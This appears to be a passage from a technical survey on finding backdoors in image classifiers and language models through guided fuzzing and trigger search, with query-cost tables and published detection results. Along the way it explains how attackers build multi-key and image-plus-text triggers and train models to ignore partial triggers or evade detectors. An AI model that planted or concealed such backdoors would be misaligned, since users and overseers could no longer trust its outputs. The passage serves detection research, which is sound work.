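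Filters that examine individual prompts did little against the attack. ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable, removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys. The complete trigger still worked more than 95% of the time after IMBERT, which removes words with suspiciously high attention scores.

### What one responsive key is worth to a fuzzer

For LLaMA-30B at 1%, a partial signal can cut the search from 29 days to about ten minutes at 1,000 queries a second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two keys have 2.5 billion combinations, but the input key works alone on 39.38% of sentences. The tester can therefore insert each token into ten sentences, which takes 500,000 queries, and look for tokens that often produce "joy". With that key in place, finding the instruction key means testing at most 50,000 more candidates. The tester has to set aside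 tokens such as "delighted", which will produce "joy" because of their meaning.

Weaker signals are harder to separate from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the model outputs "joy" on 2.4% of sentences with an innocent token and 3.4% of sentences with a key. The tester would need about 7,400 sentences per token to catch the key nine times in ten while wrongly flagging only about one token in the whole vocabulary. That is 370 million queries, which would take a little over four days, still less than the 29 days for trying every pair.

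Attackers can also use more than two keys. Huang and colleagues placed up to four in LLaMA2-7B, two in each component, and the complete trigger still worked almost every time. They did not report how often incomplete versions worked. Four keys have 2⁴ − 2 = 14 incomplete combinations, not counting misplaced keys, and the attacker has to train the model to ignore them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a prompt into many components makes it hard to prevent every false activation.

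How hard the search is depends on the largest number of keys that the tester must add at once before the output changes, so not every incomplete combination has to change the output. The table is for four keys in known positions, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a tester who knows which positions to fill first.

| Keys to add at once | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 3 minutes |
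| 2 | 5 billion | 58 days |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 4,000 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million years |

Putting many tokens in each prompt also helps, but less than it would if the keys worked anywhere. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the fully trained models responded only when each key was in its own component. If the tester puts 500 random tokens in the instruction and 500 in the input, each key has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the right place, so 1 prompt in 10,000 has both keys where they work. If the keys worked anywhere, 1 prompt in 2,500 would trigger the backdoor. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor still acts among hundreds of random words.

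### Half in the picture, half in the question

When an attacker splits a trigger between an image and a text, the text half is more likely to work alone. Huang and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions about images, using a small red patch in the centre of the image and a word in the question as keys. The patch alone did almost nothing at any poisoned share, but the word alone sometimes had a success rate above 60%. When the poisoned share rose from 1% to 5% on a visual question answering dataset, the word's success rate in LLaMA-7B fell from 21.88% to 6.00%, while the complete trigger's rose from 88.97% to 95.70%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a meaningful word has a stronger representation in a language model than a plain red patch.

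Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) found the same imbalance earlier in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. Their backdoored models answered "wallet" to any question when the image had a patch in the centre and the question began with "consider". The models received the image only through an object detector, which the attacker could not change. The detector turned the image into a list of objects and their features, and sometimes distorted or dropped the patch.

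Patches of a single colour gave an average attack success rate of up to 80.1%. The word alone activated the backdoor on almost 30% of questions, and the patch alone on fewer than 0.3%. Walmer and colleagues then designed patches that the detector reliably identified as a particular object, such as purple flowers. With the best of these, the complete trigger worked 98.3% of the time and the word alone worked 1.1% of the time. Each figure is an average over eight models trained from different random starting points.

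The composition of the training data probably explains the difference. Walmer and colleagues divided the poisoned examples into three equal groups. One had both keys and the attacker's answer, and the other two each had one key and the correct answer. Half of the poisoned questions that began with "consider" therefore had the attacker's answer, and only the patch distinguished them from the other half. If a model cannot detect the patch, the word alone should activate the backdoor up to about half the time. When Walmer and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the data and used a plain patch, the rate was 45.1%.

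Walmer and colleagues argue that a user is exponentially less likely to activate a two-key backdoor by accident. That holds for the models with the best patches, but in the models with plain patches, a user who happened to begin a question with "consider" would get the answer "wallet" almost a third of the time.

Even the 1.1% rate could help a tester. By the 3/p rule, about 270 questions per word give a 95% chance that the attacker's answer appears at least once. Testing 50,000 words would take 13.5 million queries, or under four hours at 1,000 a second. This test depends on "wallet" otherwise being a rare answer, as it should be for most questions. The same weak signal would be much harder to see in a classifier with six labels, because none of its answers are rare.

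Input-level detection suffers from the same split. Huang and colleagues adapted STRIP to image-and-text models by blending each incoming image with 100 clean images while leaving the question unchanged. They measured how often the most common answer appeared among the 100 copies, instead of entropy, because these models return text. In a test on 100 clean and 100 triggered pairs, the method caught fewer than 30% of the triggered pairs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the clean ones.

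Huang and colleagues suspect that the method fails because the answer also depends on the question, which stays the same. Their example is "What is the weather like in the image?", which tends to get the same answer even when the blended images show no weather, so clean pairs look as stable as triggered ones. Blending may also fade the red patch until the backdoor stops working, which would make triggered pairs less stable, though Huang and colleagues do not test this. They suggest choosing clean images that relate to the question.

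### A word combined with a length

Part of a composite trigger can be the input's length rather than its content. *MetaBackdoor* used length as a trigger, both alone and combined with a word. In the combined version, the backdoor was meant to act only if the input started with "cf" and had at least a set number of tokens. The training data for this version contained 3,000 clean examples and 300 each with only the word, only sufficient length, and both.

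The model again relied on the easier part of the trigger and began to respond to the word before the input was long enough. When the researchers gave more weight to counter-examples just below the required length, the word had almost no effect on short inputs, and the complete trigger still worked.

If a trigger combines a word with a minimum prompt length, the length condition adds little to the search, because a tester can make every prompt long and then only has to find the word. If the backdoor requires one exact length, the tester has to try each word at each length. With 1,000 possible lengths and 50,000 words, that is 50 million queries, or about 14 hours at 1,000 a second.

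The tester may not need to try every length, because the boundary is often blurred. In a test with length as the only trigger, the backdoor was supposed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. *MetaBackdoor* recommends testing inputs of similar meaning at controlled lengths and watching for abrupt changes in behaviour. However, the extra counter-examples sharpen the boundary, which makes it somewhat harder to find without trying every length.

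### What multi-modal fuzzing would have to do

The fuzzer that Childress and colleagues propose would generate pairs of inputs, such as a prompt and an image. It would have to vary the text's words, their positions and its length, as well as patches, colours and filters in the image. They suggest guiding the fuzzer with feedback from the model's internal states, which a tester with black-box access cannot see.

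As with any composite trigger, if neither half has an effect alone, the tester has to search pairs, and the number of pairs is the number of text candidates times the number of image candidates. If the text half has an effect alone on even a small share of inputs, the tester can find it first, keep it fixed and then search the images, whether or not the image half has an effect alone.

The table uses the earlier example of a black-and-white 3 by 3 patch (460,800 candidates) and one word from 50,000. Walmer and colleagues measured the success rates of the word alone for plain patches and for their best patch.

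| Effect of the word alone | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 billion | almost 9 months |
| Works on 1.1% of questions | 14 million | 4 hours |
| Works on 30% of questions | 960,800 | 16 minutes |

In the second and third rows, the tester first tries each word on 270 or 10 questions, then tries each patch once with the word in place, on questions where the word alone has no effect. Real patches would have far more candidates than this small one. The partial signal would save the tester from repeating the patch search for every word, but it would not reduce the number of candidate patches.

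Nobody appears to have built such a fuzzer and measured how well it works. Childress and colleagues report no experiment. The closest work is *TIJO* (2023), which reconstructs the image and text parts of a trigger together and judges whether the model is backdoored by how well the reconstruction succeeds. In tests on over 800 visual question answering models, it had to reconstruct both parts to defend effectively against two-key backdoors. But it uses optimisation instead of trying altered inputs, and it searches for the visual part in the object detector's features instead of in images. Its results support searching both channels, but they don't show how many queries a tester would need if they could only submit images and questions.

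The models for a direct test already exist in TrojVQA, the collection that Walmer and colleagues released with their 2021 paper and that *TIJO* drew on, although Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public benchmark covered triggers that combine text with images. TrojVQA contains 240 models with two-key backdoors, 360 with single-key backdoors and 240 clean models. Half of the two-key models use plain patches and half use optimised ones, so a tester could measure how often a search that starts with the words succeeds when the word alone is a strong signal and when it is a weak one.

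## Can guided fuzzing find a trigger with fewer queries?

Guided fuzzing can find many triggers with far fewer queries than a blind search, but only if a nearly right candidate scores better than a wrong one. In tests, it has exposed small patches, faint patterns and image warps, often in about a minute per label. Researchers have barely tested it on triggers whose parts must all be present, where nearly right candidates may score no better than wrong ones.

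### How ordinary fuzzers get a partial signal

Suppose a program has a hidden function that runs only if four bytes of the input match a secret value. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at once has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations to search. It can't tell from a wrong guess how many of the bytes were right.

AFL++, the fuzzer that ROSA builds on, can replace this check with four checks of one byte each. A guess with the correct first byte passes the first check and reaches code that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer detects the new coverage, keeps the input and starts varying the second byte. It needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

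In an example from Kokkonis and colleagues, an attacker alters sudo, a Unix tool for running commands as another user, so that it accepts the password "let_me_in" from anyone. Guessing all nine characters at once could take about 5 × 10²¹ attempts, while guessing them one at a time takes at most 2,304.

ROSA also has to detect when a guess has worked. It collects inputs that represent the program's normal kinds of behaviour, then pairs each new input with a similar one from the collection and compares the requests the program makes to the operating system for each. For example, wrong passwords should all lead to an error message, so a "wrong" password that starts a command is suspicious.

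Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven authentic and ten they wrote themselves. In ten eight-hour runs per backdoor, it found all 17, taking 1.5 hours on average. A person then had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per program. STRINGER, the only competing tool they could get to work, found four of the 17 and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

A neural network has no such check for the tester to split, because it recognises a trigger through sums over thousands of weights, not through a single instruction that compares the patch with a stored copy. A partial signal can come only from how the network happened to generalise during training. In the running example, suppose the tester knows where the 3 by 3 patch goes, and each correct colour value raises the probability of "ship" a little. The tester could then find the 27 values one at a time, with at most 27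 × 256 = 6,912 candidates instead of about 10⁶⁵.

The attacker may have trained the model to prevent this. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) reports that one attack, BELT, suppresses the model's response to inexact versions of the trigger while the exact trigger keeps working.

### What a wrong candidate can reveal

Hwang and Seok also calculate how much a tester can learn from wrong candidates when the model returns only a label. They consider small artificial families of models. The tester has a list of candidate triggers, exactly one of which works in each model. The tester knows how every model in the family responds to each candidate and has to find out which model is the suspect.

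If a query reveals only whether the attacker's label appeared, a wrong candidate rules out nothing but itself. With 48 candidates, the worst case takes 47 queries. If the tester sees the actual label, the cost depends on what the wrong labels mean:

- In the family called FAST, certain wrong patches return one of two harmless labels, and the choice between them reveals one binary digit of the answer. Five queries are enough.
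- In the family called SLOW, a wrong patch may separate only one possible model from the rest. The worst case takes 15 queries.

The gap widens quickly as the number of candidates grows. With about 1.6 million candidates, FAST needs 20 queries and SLOW needs 524,287. Every candidate has the same success rate in both families, and if the suspect is equally likely to be any model in the family, each query returns each label with the same probability. The label entropy is therefore also the same, so neither success rates nor entropy can predict how long a search will take.

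Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that behaved exactly as these families require, for 12, 24 and 48 candidates. The least accurate classifier still labelled 94.52% of clean images correctly. However, they trained the FAST models to give informative wrong answers, which an attacker has no reason to do. The experiment shows that labels can guide a search, but not that they do so in ordinary backdoored models.

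### Following the slope

A tester who has the weights can calculate which way to change a candidate. Neural Cleanse uses this to look for the smallest trigger that works for each label. For a label c, it minimises

Σ ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here x′ is a clean image x with the candidate patch applied, f(x′) is the model's output, and the sum runs over the clean images. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of c, so it falls as the patch raises that probability. |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets the weight given to size.

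Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. The smallest change that sends every image to that label can be no larger than the trigger, which is usually small, while other labels should need much larger changes. Neural Cleanse therefore treats one unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor.

A tester who has the weights needs only one backward pass per search step to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value. A tester who can only run the model would need 3,073 queries to measure the same slopes on one CIFAR-10 image by changing one value at a time.

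Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, replaced the calculated slope with an estimate from queries. Their method, B3D, minimises the same quantity as Neural Cleanse but needs only the class probabilities. It keeps a probability g for each entry in the mask, meaning the chance that the patch covers that point. At each step it draws k random masks m₁ to m_k and estimates the slope as

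(1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − g)

where F(mⱼ) is the loss with mask j. If masks that cover a certain pixel tend to have a lower loss, B3D raises that pixel's probability. It estimates the colours in a similar way, from k random variations of the current pattern. With k = 50, each step requires 100 evaluations of the loss, each on a batch of images.

B3D did about as well as Neural Cleanse without access to the weights. On 200 CIFAR-10 models, B3D classified 195 correctly and Neural Cleanse classified 190. Both classified all 172 traffic-sign models correctly, and both scored 96% on 200 models trained on ten ImageNet classes. A version of B3D that used only synthetic images was at most half a percentage point less accurate.

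These figures count a detection as correct even if the method also flags labels other than the true target. With single-pixel triggers on traffic signs, B3D flagged only the true target for 10 of 43 models and at least one other label as well for the remaining 33. Some of these extra flags may be correct, because Dong and colleagues checked one CIFAR-10 model with an extra flagged label and found that this label had a working trigger too.

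Dong and colleagues also tested five CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers by moving the pixel to every position in the image. The trigger still had a high success rate in many positions, so a search for this kind of trigger doesn't have to find the exact position. The triggers that B3D reconstructed were often in a different position from the original.

### When the tester sees only labels

With labels alone, a half-right patch usually looks the same as a wrong one. AEVA avoids this problem by working where labels are easy to change. To test whether "ship" is the attacker's label, it proceeds as follows:

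1. Blend a clean photograph of a dog with one of a ship until the model is about to change its answer.
2. Add small random changes to the blend, and record +1 for each one that gives "ship" and −1 for each one that does not.
3. Average the random changes, weighted by these values. The result estimates the direction in which "ship" gains fastest.
4. Use such estimates to find a small overall change that makes the model answer "ship".

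If "ship" is the attacker's label, this change tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger belongs. Otherwise it tends to spread over the image. AEVA records the height of the peak, adds up the highest peaks from the other classes, and flags a label whose total is far above the rest, without having to find a trigger that works.

*AEVA* reports tests on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three image datasets. A result on a backdoored model counted as correct only if the method identified the right label and no other.

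| Image collection | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The lowest result was 86.7%, for BadNets patches on CIFAR-10. The method works less well on large triggers because the change spreads over more pixels and the peak shrinks. On TinyImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was at least 71.7% for patches smaller than 14 by 14, but the method failed on larger patches. It also works poorly when a model has backdoors for three or more of its ten labels, because the attacker's labels no longer stand out.

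AEVA needs at least as many queries as methods with access to the model's output probabilities. For one CIFAR-10 label, a single round of estimates takes about 8,000 queries for each of the nine other classes, or about 72,000 in total. Covering all ten labels takes about 720,000, and the search needs repeated estimates.

Some triggers are easy to expose without any guidance. In another experiment in *AEVA*, the trigger was a random pattern that covered the whole CIFAR-10 image at 10% strength. Adding faint random noise to normal images made the backdoored models misclassify 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for normally trained models. With a 4 by 4 trigger of the same strength, the misclassification rate was 1.41%. A tester could still notice this difference with about a thousand noisy images, since a clean model should get about two wrong and the backdoored one about 14. With a 2 by 2 trigger,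 the rate was 0.24%, too close to the clean rate to be useful.

### How DeBackdoor searches

DeBackdoor is the closest of these methods to guided fuzzing. It changes a candidate at random, runs it on 32 clean images, and uses the result to decide whether to keep the change. It needs a template for each kind of trigger, which defines what the search can vary:

- **Patch:** the position, size and colours of a block of pixels.
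- **Blend:** a pattern over the whole image and its strength at each pixel.
- **Warp:** a small grid of numbers that controls how the image bends. The largest grid has 72 numbers.
- **Faint noise:** a blend with a tight limit on its strength, used against an attack called LIRA that generates different noise for every image.

The plain attack success rate is a poor guide. A small improvement in a patch rarely changes any label, so the rate stays the same. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. For each image, they take the model's output for the target label and subtract the highest output for any other label. If this difference is δ, the smoothed rate is the average over the b clean images of

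1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

A difference of zero counts as half a success. A large λ brings the result close to the plain success rate, while a smaller one gives more credit to near misses. The table shows the formula applied to the dog photograph from the running example, with λ = 5 and the output probabilities used earlier.

| | δ | Plain success | Smoothed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.92 | 0 | 0.01 |
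| Half-matching patch | −0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Complete trigger | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Only the smoothed score shows that the half-matching patch is worth keeping.

Popovic and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.6. If the outputs were probabilities, the score could then only range from 35% to 65%, but they report scores from about 10% to 99.9%. The search probably uses the raw scores that go into the softmax function, whose differences can be much larger than 1. These differences are margins, which a tester can also calculate from the probabilities.

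The search itself is simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes one small change per step, such as recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. If the score improves, it keeps the change. If not, it may still keep the change, with a probability that depends on a "temperature" T:

T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

Here k is the current step, s is the total number of steps, and ε controls how quickly the temperature T falls. With ε = 100 and 10,000 steps, T starts near 1, falls to about 0.49 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 1,000, and reaches zero at the end. The high temperature early on lets the search leave a mediocre candidate that no single small change would improve.

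Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing is guaranteed to reach the best candidate given enough steps. The guarantee does not help if every wrong candidate gets the same score, because annealing is then a blind search with the same limit as any other.

The method runs one search per target label and declares the model backdoored if the best trigger scores above 95%.

### What DeBackdoor found

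The main test used 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition to find backdoored image classifiers. The attackers made the backdoors harder to detect by starting from clean models and keeping them statistically similar to the originals during training. Half of the trigger types were patches and half were blends.

DeBackdoor beat AEVA, B3D, Neural Cleanse and all 39 entries in the competition, including one that used a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 example models. It ranked every backdoored model above every clean one (an AUROC of 1.0) for blended triggers on all four datasets and for patch triggers on three of them.

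The exception was patches on handwritten digits, where the AUROC was 0.9 and the method identified the right target label 94.4% of the time. This happened because the patches were large enough to redraw a digit. On clean models, the patches the search found were clustered in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

The comparison with AEVA somewhat favors DeBackdoor, which uses the model's full output, while AEVA uses only labels. Popovic and colleagues attribute DeBackdoor's advantage over AEVA and B3D partly to its smoothed score. That explanation fits AEVA, but B3D also uses a score that changes gradually, so its weaker results must have another cause. Popovic and colleagues suggest that B3D's search gets stuck on mediocre candidates more easily.

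An experiment on λ gives better evidence that guidance helps. Detection got much worse as Popovic and colleagues raised λ, which brings the score closer to the plain success rate. They had deliberately shortened these searches to make differences visible, so a longer search might have made up some of the loss.

DeBackdoor mostly found triggers other than the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, the textures of the triggers it found had an average similarity of 0.021 to the attacker's, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.007 for random textures. Yet they usually had a higher success rate than the attacker's. Planting one trigger evidently created many others, which makes the search much easier.

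### A perfect ranking does not supply a threshold

Popovic and colleagues also tested WaNet's warps and LIRA's noise. Some of these attacks send every image to one label, while others send each class to a different label, for example dogs to "frog" and frogs to "horse". The AUROC was 1.0 in every case. The table gives the average score, in per cent, of the best trigger the search found.

| Models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
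|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, searched for warps | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Warp, one target label | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Warp, different label per class | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Clean, searched for faint noise | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| LIRA, one target label | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| LIRA, different label per class | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

Four of the six LIRA groups average below 95, so the usual threshold would miss many of these models. The search scores lower here because it looks for one fixed noise pattern, while the attack makes a new one for each image. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the template is only approximate, and any value between about 16 and 59 would separate the LIRA averages.

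A tester with one suspect model and no clean ones for comparison would not know this range. The same lower threshold would raise false alarms elsewhere, since the best patches on clean digit models can approach 100%. The tester would have to use clean models for a similar task to set a threshold for each template and size limit.

Backdoors that send each class to a different label also need more searches. DeBackdoor uses images from one class at a time and tries each target label, which takes 90 searches for ten labels and 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs. Warps take only 1,000 steps, or 32,000 queries, per search, so the traffic sign searches would use about 58 million queries. At the reported speed of about 15 seconds per search, they would take more than seven hours on one graphics processor, though they can run in parallel.

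For patches, the figure of 320,000 queries per label assumes that the search stores the score of its current trigger. The published algorithm rescores that trigger at every step, which would double the number of queries. Even without the doubling, searching all the labels of a 1,000-label classifier would take 320 million queries.

The method also depends on having a suitable template. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it. Still, the patch template found backdoors in models that each had up to ten triggers of varying patterns and positions.

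DeBackdoor was less reliable when the trigger worked on only one class of image. In that setting, it caught 76% of blended triggers and 74% of photo-filter triggers on traffic signs. FreeEagle, a detector that inspects the model's internals, caught 84% of the photo-filter triggers.

### Guidance from inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can look for a response to part of a trigger before the output changes. Jin and colleagues observed such a response in a small image classifier. The more of the trigger an image contained, the more closely the chain of neurons that contributed most to the prediction resembled the chain that the complete trigger activates.

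CatchBackdoor measures how strongly each neuron affects the prediction, using the slope of the model's loss with respect to that neuron's activation. It links the top three neurons in each layer into a chain and changes the input to increase their influence. In tests on handwritten digits, the chain settled after about 35 rounds on much the same neurons, whether the search began with a digit, an unrelated image or random noise. The method then works backwards from this chain to a pattern in the image and applies its 50% rule for label changes to that pattern.

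One benefit is that trigger size matters less. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that changed label when each method added its reconstructed trigger. A dash means the method did not detect the backdoor. K-Arm is another detector that uses gradients.

| Trigger size (pixels) | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 81.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 by 10 | – | 78.4% | 80.4% |
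| 18 by 18 | – | – | 72.8% |
| 22 by 22 | – | – | 70.2% |

Neural Cleanse fails early because it looks for an unusually small trigger. Few attackers would use a 22 by 22 patch because it is so visible, covering 47% of the image, but attacks that slightly alter every pixel cause the same problem for methods that expect small triggers.

CatchBackdoor also works without clean images. Starting from random noise, it changed 60% to 90% of labels in models with four kinds of backdoor. It changed only 55% to 61% of labels, just above the 50% threshold, in models backdoored with DFST, an attack designed to evade detection. Jin and colleagues also assume that the model has only one trigger and one target label.

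Recent work still uses both kinds of access. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for triggers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after a training provider has adapted it for a customer. It needs the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images. Its search maximises the gap between the target label's score and the highest other score, the same quantity that DeBackdoor smooths. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) needs only queries and no clean images, but it checks incoming inputs, where any trigger would already be present, and does not search the model for one.

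### Triggers whose parts must all be present

None of DeBackdoor's eight attacks has separate parts that must appear together. The closest is a backdoor that activates only when an image shows both a ram and a green meadow. DeBackdoor found this backdoor in every affected model, with no false alarms, while FreeEagle found it in 62%. But the ram is one of the classifier's own labels, so a tester who searches one class at a time already has that half of the trigger and only needs to find the meadow.

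*AEVA* includes a small test with scattered triggers, whose pixels do not form a single block, and the method identified all ten models. Although these triggers look composite, some of their pixels may well have worked without the others, since the description of the attack mentions no training to make the model ignore incomplete patterns. Jin and colleagues cite the composite attack by Lin, Xu and colleagues, in which two ordinary objects must appear together, as one that existing detectors handle badly, but they do not include it among the eleven attacks in their main comparison.

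B3D's tests include models with two triggers, each of which worked alone. When both triggers led to the same label, the method found only one. This was enough to reject the model, but if the backdoor had needed both, the search would have had to find them together.

A guided search could still find a two-part trigger if either part raised the score by itself, as one key did in the less thoroughly trained language models that Huang, Zhao and colleagues attacked. Otherwise the search would have no guidance. If the trigger were two black-and-white 3 by 3 patches, each with 460,800 possible versions, there would be about 100 billion pairs. A search of 10,000 steps, the length DeBackdoor used for single patches, would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of trying the right pair.

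## Do these methods work on language models?

Some of these methods work on language models under favourable conditions. Researchers have found backdoors in models of up to about 14 billion parameters without knowing the trigger or the attacker's chosen output. In most of these tests, however, poisoned examples made up 10% to 80% of the training data, and the attacker's output was usually a fixed piece of text. The approach that works best on composite triggers searches for that text rather than the trigger.

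### What changes when the output is text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor run one search per label, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches. A tester can't run one search per answer for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, answers of seven tokens.

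The tester also may not know what a bad answer looks like, because the attacker can choose any malicious activity, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes.

Label flips have no exact counterpart in language models, because adding almost any word to a prompt can change the wording of the answer. A tester can instead look for unrelated questions that suddenly get similar answers, which resembles many images flipping to one label. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) put each candidate trigger in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical formula for water. They scored the answers' similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical answers and the overlap in words and short phrases. If a candidate changed this score by more than 0.5, they classified the model as backdoored.

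This rule works for any fixed output. It fails if the output depends on the request, as when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code. To detect insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the generated code for known security flaws and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. This method requires the tester to guess the kind of harm in advance.

Entropy also needs adapting. For a response of S tokens, the tester can compute the entropy of the model's prediction at each step and take the average:

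H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_S) / S

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the entropy at each step can reach about 15 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is at most 0.23 bits. But a clean model also has low entropy when it names the capital of France, so Bullwinkel and colleagues measured entropy on open-ended requests, such as describing the colour of the sky in unusual terms, where a fall would be easy to see. They found that triggers lowered entropy, as in most of the image experiments. The fall was large when the backdoor always produced the same text and smaller when it produced insecure code, which can still vary.

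### Long runs of certainty

A tester can detect this fall without seeing the full distribution. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probability of the top token at each step and raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. In an ordinary answer, the model regularly reaches a point where several continuations are plausible, so the top probability drops and the count restarts.

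The proposed explanation is repetition during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three passes over the data, the attacker's text appears 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times, so the model memorises the attacker's text far more strongly.

The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The five triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and three writing styles (the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry). In the main experiments, the attacker's output was a command that downloads and runs a program. The table shows the average share of triggered inputs that caused an alarm and, after the slash, the share of clean inputs that did.

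| Model | Social reasoning questions | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

Detection is excellent, but the false alarms are a serious problem for a service that answers millions of ordinary questions. The worst case was Qwen on common-sense questions, where the false alarm rate reached 25% for some triggers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on those questions or similar ones, which would make it highly confident in its answers even when no trigger was present. The check increased the average response time only slightly, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

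The method also needs a long, fixed output. An attacker's text of fewer than ten tokens may never complete the required run, and training the model on several versions of the text would create points where the model is unsure. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection about triggers with several possible outputs. Its claim that ConfGuard is impractical for large vocabularies seems mistaken, since ConfGuard only watches the tokens that the model produces. The paper's own detector checks how readily a model learns a second backdoor, which requires a clean model for comparison.

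ConfGuard is an input-level method, but a fuzzer could use the same signal as an oracle because the tester doesn't need to know the attacker's text. To reduce false alarms, the fuzzer could require the same confident text to appear on several unrelated prompts.

### Rewriting the input until the label flips back

*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier method that applied fuzzing to text classifiers, which still have a fixed list of labels. It used ChatGPT to paraphrase each incoming text and checked whether the classifier's label changed. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning, so a clean text should keep its label. If the paraphrase removes a trigger, the label should change to the correct one.

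Simple instructions to paraphrase often left the trigger in place, because ChatGPT merely swapped a few words for synonyms. Yan and colleagues therefore fuzzed the instructions:

1. Start with a few instructions that ask for a paraphrase in a certain style.
2. Choose the one that best separates clean from triggered texts, and have ChatGPT write about 30 variations by changing keywords, copying the phrasing, or mixing instructions.
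3. Keep a variation if it separates the texts better than any before it, or if it corrects the label of a triggered text that no earlier instruction had corrected.
4. Repeat until the result is good enough.

The second condition in step 3 serves the same purpose as code coverage in software fuzzing. One successful instruction, which asked for text "gossiping like a school girl", turned a review in the style of the Bible into modern English and removed the trigger.

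The tester needs triggered texts to score the instructions. Yan and colleagues made substitutes for these texts with PICCOLO, a tool that reconstructs a working trigger from clean texts. Such optimisation tools usually need the model's weights, so the full method is probably not black-box, even though the final check uses only labels.

The table compares the F1 scores of ParaFuzz, STRIP, the word-deleting filter ONION and RAP, which adds its own trigger to each text and flags those whose predicted probability then falls unusually little. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of triggered texts caught), and a perfect score is 100.

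| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | ParaFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 13.7 | 57.7 | 14.8 | 89.6 |
| Rare word, planted by changing only its internal representation | 60.8 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 93.4 |
| Sentence structure | 11.2 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 77.6 |
| Average over 27 models, including 24 from TrojAI | 36.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 90.1 |

ONION did about as well as ParaFuzz when the trigger was an out-of-place word, since deleting that word removes the trigger. ParaFuzz did far better when the trigger was a style or sentence structure, because deleting single words doesn't remove it.

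These scores come from tests in which about half the texts were triggered. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ParaFuzz had 94.3% precision and 66.0% recall, which implies false alarms on about 4% of clean texts. If only one text in 1,000 were triggered, there would be about 60 false alarms for every correct detection.

The method does not carry over directly to a chatbot, because even a clean model may word its answer differently when a question is paraphrased. It is also an input-level method.

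### Feeding a model its own output

A tester who has only a text interface can let the model write the test inputs. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026), the researchers sent a model an ordinary message, such as "How do I make coffee?", and used its reply as the next message. They repeated this for up to ten steps, stopping early if a reply contained a sign of the backdoor. Each step started a new conversation without the earlier messages.

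In fuzzing terms, the ordinary messages are the seeds and the model itself generates the mutations. Each output determines the next query, but the method doesn't score inputs to find promising ones. The oracle is a check for suspicious words.

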